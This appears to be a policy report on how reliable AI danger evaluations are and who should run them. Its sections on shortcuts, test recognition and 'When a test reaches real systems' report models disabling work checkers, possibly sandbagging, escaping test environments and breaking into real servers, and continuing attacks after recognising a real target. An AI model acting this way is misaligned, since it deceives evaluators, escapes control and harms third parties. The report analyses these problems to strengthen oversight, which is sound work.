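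Testers also have to decide which questions they want the score to represent. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which presents the February 2026 report NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy is usually what matters for safety, because an attacker won't use only the test questions.

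Asking each question several times helps much more with benchmark accuracy. Suppose a test has n questions and the model attempts each one k times. Let B be the variance between questions, which is high if the model finds some much harder than others, and W the variance within a question, which is high if the model gets the same question right one time and wrong the next. The margins of error are then roughly:

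benchmark accuracy: ±1.96 × √(W ÷ nk)

generalized accuracy: ±1.96 × √(B ÷ n + W ÷ nk)

If the model that scored 44% on 50 tasks got the same score with ten attempts at each, and the two kinds of variance were equal, the margin of error would be about 3 points for its score on this particular test and 10 points for its success rate on all such tasks. The model would clearly not be covered by a law that applied to models scoring at least 50% on this test. It might be covered if the law applied to models able to solve at least half of all such tasks, because its true success rate on those could be from 34% to 54%.

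NIST tested its methods on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It recommends considering a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, which narrows the margins of error but relies on more assumptions. On one science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a model that fails questions labelled easy will also fail those labelled hard.

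### False passes and false alarms

A false pass occurs when a dangerous model scores below the line, and a false alarm when a safe enough model scores above it. The table shows how often each would happen, assuming a model is dangerous if it can solve at least half of all tasks of a given kind. It compares a model whose true success rate is 55% with one whose true rate is 45%.

| Rule | Chance of a false pass for the 55% model | Chance of a false alarm for the 45% model |
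|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, restrict the model at 25 correct | 20% | 28% |
| 50 tasks, restrict the model at 20 correct | 1% | 80% |
| 500 tasks, restrict the model at 250 correct | 1% | 1% |

With 50 tasks, the regulator can nearly eliminate false passes only by accepting many more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a high score leads to, which is a policy question. Lawmakers should therefore make this choice openly instead of leaving it to whoever designs the test.

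The choice is much easier with 500 tasks, but 500 different tasks can be hard to produce. Repeating one task is easier, but 500 runs on the Zero Energy network would give a precise success rate only for that network, and would cost about $84,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run.

Retesting can also undermine a rule. If the company with the 55% model could take three separate 50-task tests and submit the best result, its chance of a false pass would rise from 20% to about 49%. One remedy is *preregistration*, in which testers fix their methods before they start. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, calls this best practice in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A regulator would also need to require companies to report every run.

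### Whether the test measures the danger

A precise score is of little use if the tasks have little to do with the danger. *Construct validity* is how well a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark designers deal with construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

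Bean and colleagues found that about 78% of the papers they reviewed defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether one model beat another by luck. Many designers also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle harder ones.

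When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers benchmarks of every kind, from reasoning to writing code, and stops in 2024. It gives regulators good reason to ask for evidence of validity, but it doesn't show that any particular test for danger is invalid.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies listed in the European Code of Practice. They used a language model to classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, after checking its labels against human experts' labels on a sample of 597. Only 31 questions were about offensive hacking and 17 about CBRN weapons. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

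These numbers depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. A general-knowledge exam called MMLU supplied 59% of the questions, and the six benchmarks didn't include specialised danger tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test or Cybench. The study shows that a company couldn't satisfy the Code with the general scores it advertises at launch, but it doesn't show that companies leave these dangers untested.

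Prandi and colleagues link 88% of the questions to the risk of harmful manipulation, but this figure overstates how well the questions test for that risk. Nearly all of these test for factual errors or social bias, and only 642 test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

Specialised tests can also have validity problems, as the gap between virology scores and novices' success in the laboratory showed. A regulator should ask the designers of such a test which step towards harm the test measures, and what evidence links higher scores to a greater chance of completing that step.

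### Getting the model's best work

Luck can push a score up or down, but poor elicitation usually makes a model look weaker than it is. Testers may use a confusing prompt, allow too little time for reasoning, or count a refusal as a wrong answer. They may also rent the model from a cloud provider that runs a compressed, less capable version. Adding more questions doesn't fix any of these problems, since each one affects the whole test.

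NAAIMES wants testers to experiment with prompts and settings and record each change, but it warns them against adjusting prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. The prompts then suit those questions unusually well, and the score is too high. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a handful of questions to explore, 70% to 80% to adjust the prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.

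Using only some of the questions for the final score makes the result less precise. Larch, the hypothetical virology model, was tested on 200 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. If the testers kept only 50 of those for the final score, the margin would be about 14 points, and they could no longer be confident that Larch, at 62%, was above the 50% threshold. A test for legal use therefore needs many more questions than the final score alone would require.

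Elicitation also conflicts with treating companies equally. NAAIMES wants testers to score every model in the same way but accepts that different models may need different prompts. If a regulator gives every model the same prompt, it may miss the danger in a model that does badly with that wording but very well with another. An attacker would keep trying prompts until one worked, so it is better to find each model's best prompt when testing for danger.

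Testers can always try one more prompt, so someone has to decide when to stop. Under the European Code, testers should match what the relevant attackers could do. A regulator could make that more concrete by setting a budget, for example two weeks of an expert's time and $10,000 of computing. Companies would then know how hard testers would try, and no company could get a lower score by testing less thoroughly.

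The network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps, to catch compressed or faulty versions of a model. This is sensible for accidental faults, but if the developer had elicited the model's capabilities poorly and an outside tester made the same mistakes, the tester would take the matching low score as confirmation.

### Leaked answers and shortcuts

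Test questions that leak into the training data tend to cause false alarms on a capability evaluation, because a model that has memorized the answers looks more capable than it is. On a safeguard evaluation, they tend to cause false passes, because a model that has learned to refuse the exact requests in the test may still answer other harmful requests.

Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on data from two mathematics benchmarks. Leaks are more likely when designers reuse old questions, and Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier Astra model, scored lower when OpenAI tested it on more recent software flaws. Leaks may explain part of that drop, although the newer tasks may simply have been harder.

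Models can also find shortcuts during the test. NAAIMES's examples include searching for the answers online, finding a solution file that the testers left behind, and disabling the part of a program that checks the work. It recommends turning off internet access where the task doesn't need it, using another model to scan the records for cheating, and having people check a sample of that model's verdicts.

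NIST's new testing platform addresses leaks by keeping its test data private. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) explains that outside experts supply a task and unpublished data, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The platform started in July 2026 with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. They therefore don't measure whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. NIST hopes to expand the platform to hundreds of tasks and enable it to protect sensitive but unclassified data.

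A similar platform could eventually host some danger tests, though fewer people could check secret questions for mistakes.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports safety tests of one of the company's smaller models. One set of tests put the model in extreme situations, including a chance to frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The company expected that the model had also recognised the test in many cases where it didn't say so, and didn't trust the results to show how it would really behave.

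Test recognition matters most when testers want to know how a model tends to behave, because a model that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual. It distorts a capability evaluation only if the model also sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model that deliberately gave a wrong answer without explaining why could look just like one that was unable to answer correctly.

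NAAIMES advises testers to report any sign that a model has recognised a test and to discuss how this could affect the result. It also warns that the absence of such signs is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, and that there is no settled way to measure recognition that a model doesn't express. Testers can make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes, or look for odd patterns, such as a model that writes excellent software but fails simple hacking puzzles.

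Monitoring real use after release avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it comes too late to inform the decision whether to release a model. In March 2026, NIST published a report on the challenges of such monitoring.

### What the published guidance covers

NIST's AI 800 series and the network's guide are voluntary. The series began with a draft, listed in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), on how developers should manage the risk that people deliberately misuse their models. The second document covers running tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it as a draft and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The network built on this second document.

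| Guidance or platform | Problems it addresses | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | Choosing a suitable benchmark, running it properly and reporting the result | Tests other than automated benchmarks |
| NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026) | Luck, and how far a score applies to similar questions | Errors that affect the whole test, such as weak elicitation |
| NAAIMES guide (July 2026) | Validity, elicitation, leaked answers, shortcuts and test recognition | What the results mean, and tests of safeguards, AI agents or human uplift |
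| NIST's AITE platform (July 2026) | Leaked answers | Weapons and hacking |

The network's guide could help testers confirm that Larch's score is 62%, but it doesn't address whether 62% is too dangerous. It also leaves out several of the tests that matter most to regulators, including cyber ranges (in which the model acts as an agent) and laboratory trials with volunteers. It refers readers to other guidance for these. The network's next guides will focus particularly on agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

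AISI also describes advice from individual members. The French institute wants testers to settle, before they start, which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. If companies had followed this advice, Mowshowitz would have had an answer when he asked what score would have put Anthropic's newest model over its upper biology threshold. The Canadian institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, wants evaluators to publish enough for readers to understand and trust a result, but would let them withhold details that could help an attacker or spoil the test.

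Lawmakers could make part of this guidance binding without choosing a pass mark. For example, a regulator could refuse to consider any score submitted without the number of attempts, the settings, the margin of error and a record of discarded runs.

### When a test reaches real systems

OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and then broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

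Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed records of 141,006 past test runs and found six that had led to unauthorised access at three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

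The three models involved reacted differently. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that its target was real. An experimental model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded that it was not, which shows that a model can also mistake the real world for a test.

That mistake doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic later edited a record of the incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, but pointed out that the models had kept to the exercise and never hid what they did.

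Government testers had the same problem. In late July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber evaluation. In 10 of 122 runs, models had taken 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Out-Law reports that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and that nobody had told them what they must not do with it.

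These incidents also show that a short test is likely to miss rare behaviour. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs went wrong, or about 1 in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a tester who did 300 of them would have had a 99% chance of seeing no incidents. AISI found a rate of 8% in a test where the internet was open from the start, so a rate measured under one set of conditions may be a poor guide to the rate under another.

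#### What this means for mandatory tests

If a law requires capability evaluations with safeguards off, someone has to run a potentially dangerous model without those safeguards. The law should therefore set security standards for the tests that apply to the developer, outside evaluators and the regulator. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular suggests that the law should also specify who is responsible for checking that a test environment is sealed.

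The reliability of a test result depends just as much on monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system, which the company had built by the end of August, that blocks an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The European Commission can make a company switch off logging to keep an official test secret, but the Commission would then have to watch for escapes itself.

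Containment can make a test less realistic. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). A real attacker would have web access, so a test without it may understate the danger. Saved copies of web pages would restore some realism, but testers still couldn't see how a model deals with a live site.

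If a regulator asks for 500 runs instead of 50 to narrow the margin of error, it also gives the model ten times as many chances to escape.

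## Does it matter who writes and runs the test?

Careful testers can avoid many of the errors that make scores unreliable, but they also have to want an accurate answer. A developer with a launch date would prefer its model to score below the threshold, and an outside evaluator may want the developer to hire it again. The best evidence on how much such interests distort results comes from factories in India.

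### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must send the regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who measures pollutants in its air and wastewater. Under the rules, an auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

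*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 of these plants. They changed the rules for about half the plants, chosen at random. For this group, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it couldn't choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

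Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new rules made false passes 80% less likely. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

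Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

Back-checks should be easier to do for AI models than for factory pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second team can test the same version of a model if the developer keeps it available. Twelve runs on Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardest cyber range, would cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. If an evaluator reported that Larch, the hypothetical virology model, scored 48%, just under the 50% threshold, and a second team got 62%, the regulator would know to look into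 the evaluator's report.

Skewed results would be harder to detect in AI because there are so few frontier developers. The researchers had readings from hundreds of plants, so they could see that suspiciously many fell just below the limit. A regulator with only a handful of models couldn't see such a pattern, so it would need to repeat far more than a fifth of the tests. If an evaluator wrote ten reports a year and skewed three, a 20% chance of back-checking each report would give the regulator only a 49% chance of checking at least one of the three. Raising the chance for each report to 50% would increase that to 88%.

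### Cars, aircraft and banks

In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. The cars ran their full pollution controls in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. University researchers had exposed the gap by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. A regulator should therefore let outsiders check a product in ordinary use as well as in the official test. This is much harder for AI, because outsiders can rent a car but need the developer to supply a model with its safeguards off. A model may also recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to, so the result can be misleading even if the company is honest.

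Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control system pushed the nose down because of a bad reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing made the system much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. The FAA office responsible had about 45 people to oversee roughly 1,500 Boeing employees. Delegation is dangerous if the regulator has too few experts to notice an important change. AI regulators are worse off than the FAA in one respect, because they don't have detailed design rules to check a developer's work against. But an outside AI auditor, unlike the Boeing employees who did certification work, wouldn't be on the developer's staff.

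The Basel II rules of 2004 let large banks use their own models to measure the risk of their loans, and a lower estimate meant that they had to hold less capital to absorb losses. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes these international rules, compared how different banks rated the same borrowers. The differences could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction. The rules clearly gave banks a reason to underestimate risk, though the differences don't prove that any bank cheated. In 2017 the committee agreed that a bank's own models could not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. An AI regulator could similarly limit how far a company's own estimate can reduce its duties. But banking supervisors had a standard formula on which to base the limit, and they can compare predictions with decades of actual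 defaults, while nobody has an equivalent of either for AI catastrophes.

These cases don't show that companies should never test their own products. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, companies have to show that their products are safe, usually by testing them, while government agencies define the acceptable risk and inspect. AI companies have mostly done the testing, the risk-setting and the inspection themselves, although the European Union's enforcement powers have begun to change who does the last two.

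### Who sits on the committees

Outsiders may not know whose interests a rule-writing committee represents. JTC 21, which drafts standards for the EU's AI Act, doesn't publish a list of its members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched online and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 16% came from academia and think tanks, and 9% from civil society.

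The committee has more than 300 experts, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), so the campaigners' count covers fewer than half of them. People who advertise their work online may also not be typical. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that a questionnaire had found the opposite, with civil society, public authorities, academics and independents making up more than half. Both could be right, because companies alone were only 38% of the campaigners' sample and the result depends largely on whether consultants count as independents. Consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them.

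A head count also doesn't show coordination, because a multinational can join the national delegation of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had all made much the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. On the other hand, an association of small businesses leads the group that wrote the quality-management standard. About a dozen Commission officials also reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were.

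The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Without minutes, outsiders can't tell who proposed a change, and so can't show whether companies weakened the text.

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice was more open. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists model developers, other businesses, academics and civil society among those at the first meeting, and participants later sent the chairs 354 written comments on the first draft. But developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Kroet (*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025) reports a complaint by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl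 that other participants could do little in their workshops beyond voting for questions with emojis. A Commission spokesperson replied that everyone had the same opportunity "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the separate developer workshops, which the Commission itself announced, although it promised to share minutes with the other participants. Near the end of the drafting, Nemitz and Oueslati (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025) objected that a few leading American companies had privileged access.

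The final Code lets companies set their own thresholds, which could mean that the lobbying worked or that the drafters didn't know what numbers to write.

### Who pays the evaluators, and what they see

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms for outside evaluators in unusual detail. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline payment. Payment never depends on the result. Some evaluators get early versions of a model with fewer safeguards, or can read the model's reasoning. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications, which it says is to protect confidential information and check accuracy.

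Paying evaluators regardless of the result removes one of the pressures that corrupted audits in Gujarat, but the other remains because OpenAI still chooses whom to invite next time. OpenAI also has the right to approve publications, so an evaluator who finds something alarming in an unreleased model can't tell the public without its permission. There is no evidence that OpenAI has suppressed such a finding, but these terms would make it hard for outsiders to know if it had.

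A company can also limit which questions an investigation covers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI published its own analysis of that question the same day and acknowledged that training had reinforced complex cheating, but outsiders could not check that analysis.

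Evaluators who work without a contract have less protection. Stanford HAI found in 2025 that no major AI developer offered them comprehensive protections and that company policies often discouraged their work. By contrast, the researchers who caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests didn't need the company's permission to test its cars.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded in 2026 by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, refuses money from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models. In August it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on encrypted hardware that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. It gave the results only to Google. The method could stop a developer from training its model on secret questions, and the encryption should add less than 5% to the computing cost. But AVERI couldn't inspect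 all of Google's code and relied partly on Google's own services to verify the set-up, and the model was small enough to run on one chip.

### Whether governments can judge the results

Even honest reports are of little use if nobody in government can judge their quality. The EU's AI Office began enforcement with only about 40 safety staff, though in 2025 it had invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with safety testing. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, but it has no power to block a release. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that later became CAISI.

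A regulator given more power may not get more experts. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would give a new Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks and for licensing private auditors. The bill authorised no budget for the office and no special pay for technical staff, although the June draft had provided both for CAISI. The office could easily end up in the FAA's position, approving work it lacks the staff to examine.

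### The case for insiders

Independence does not make up for a lack of skill. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside firm let Anthropic's models reach the internet during tests, and the UK institute made a network error when it set up Zero Energy. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it", and that good evaluations are hard to build. An outsider who prompts a model poorly and reports that it is harmless may do more damage than a company that tests it well but has a stake in the result.

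Some tests also need resources that few outsiders have. Before releasing its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to make them as dangerous as it could, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. It judged that few organisations outside the major laboratories could repeat this, so it asked outsiders to review its methods instead. OpenAI says the reviewers' advice led it to change the retraining. Such a review can find mistakes in a method, but it is weaker than a back-check because the company still produces the results.

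People from industry have also written good safety rules. In the early twentieth century, boiler explosions killed many Americans, including 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905. About a decade later, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler code, written by a committee that included boiler makers, an insurer and two professors. States made the code law, inspectors enforced it, and explosions became much rarer, though better materials also helped. Even Corporate Europe Observatory cites historians who credit engineers with writing useful standards that governments were rarely willing to set.

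The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, bring independent methods and supply missing expertise. For example, SecureBio found the weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra because it knew what to ask, even though OpenAI knew the model better.

### Arrangements worth trying

The evidence best supports letting developers help write and run tests, but not choose the evaluator or pay it directly. Each developer could pay into a fund, which the regulator would use to pay evaluators it assigns from a qualified list. Brundage has suggested a similar rule, under which "auditees can pay but not select". The regulator would also pay a second team to repeat a random share of the tests, and give less work to evaluators whose results the second team couldn't reproduce. Developers could still give advice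 on prompts and point out errors, but they couldn't delay the report to the regulator.

The accuracy bonus would need to work differently from the one in Gujarat. For capability evaluations, the regulator should pay more to whichever team gets the better performance from a model on fresh questions, because getting it to solve a new problem shows that it can, and a failed attempt shows much less. Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other would give them all a reason to use the same ordinary prompts.

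No one has tried this for AI, and there may be too few qualified evaluators for random assignment to make much difference. We also don't know whether a more balanced committee would write better thresholds, or whether government testers are more accurate than private ones. The NSA's benchmark is particularly hard to assess because the agency both sets the threshold and applies it in secret.

A regulator could find out whether assigning evaluators works by randomising individual tests instead of companies. If five developers each commissioned 20 evaluations a year, the regulator could assign the evaluator for 50 of the 100, picked at random, and let the developers choose for the rest. A separate team would then repeat a sample of tests from both groups, without knowing which group each test came from.
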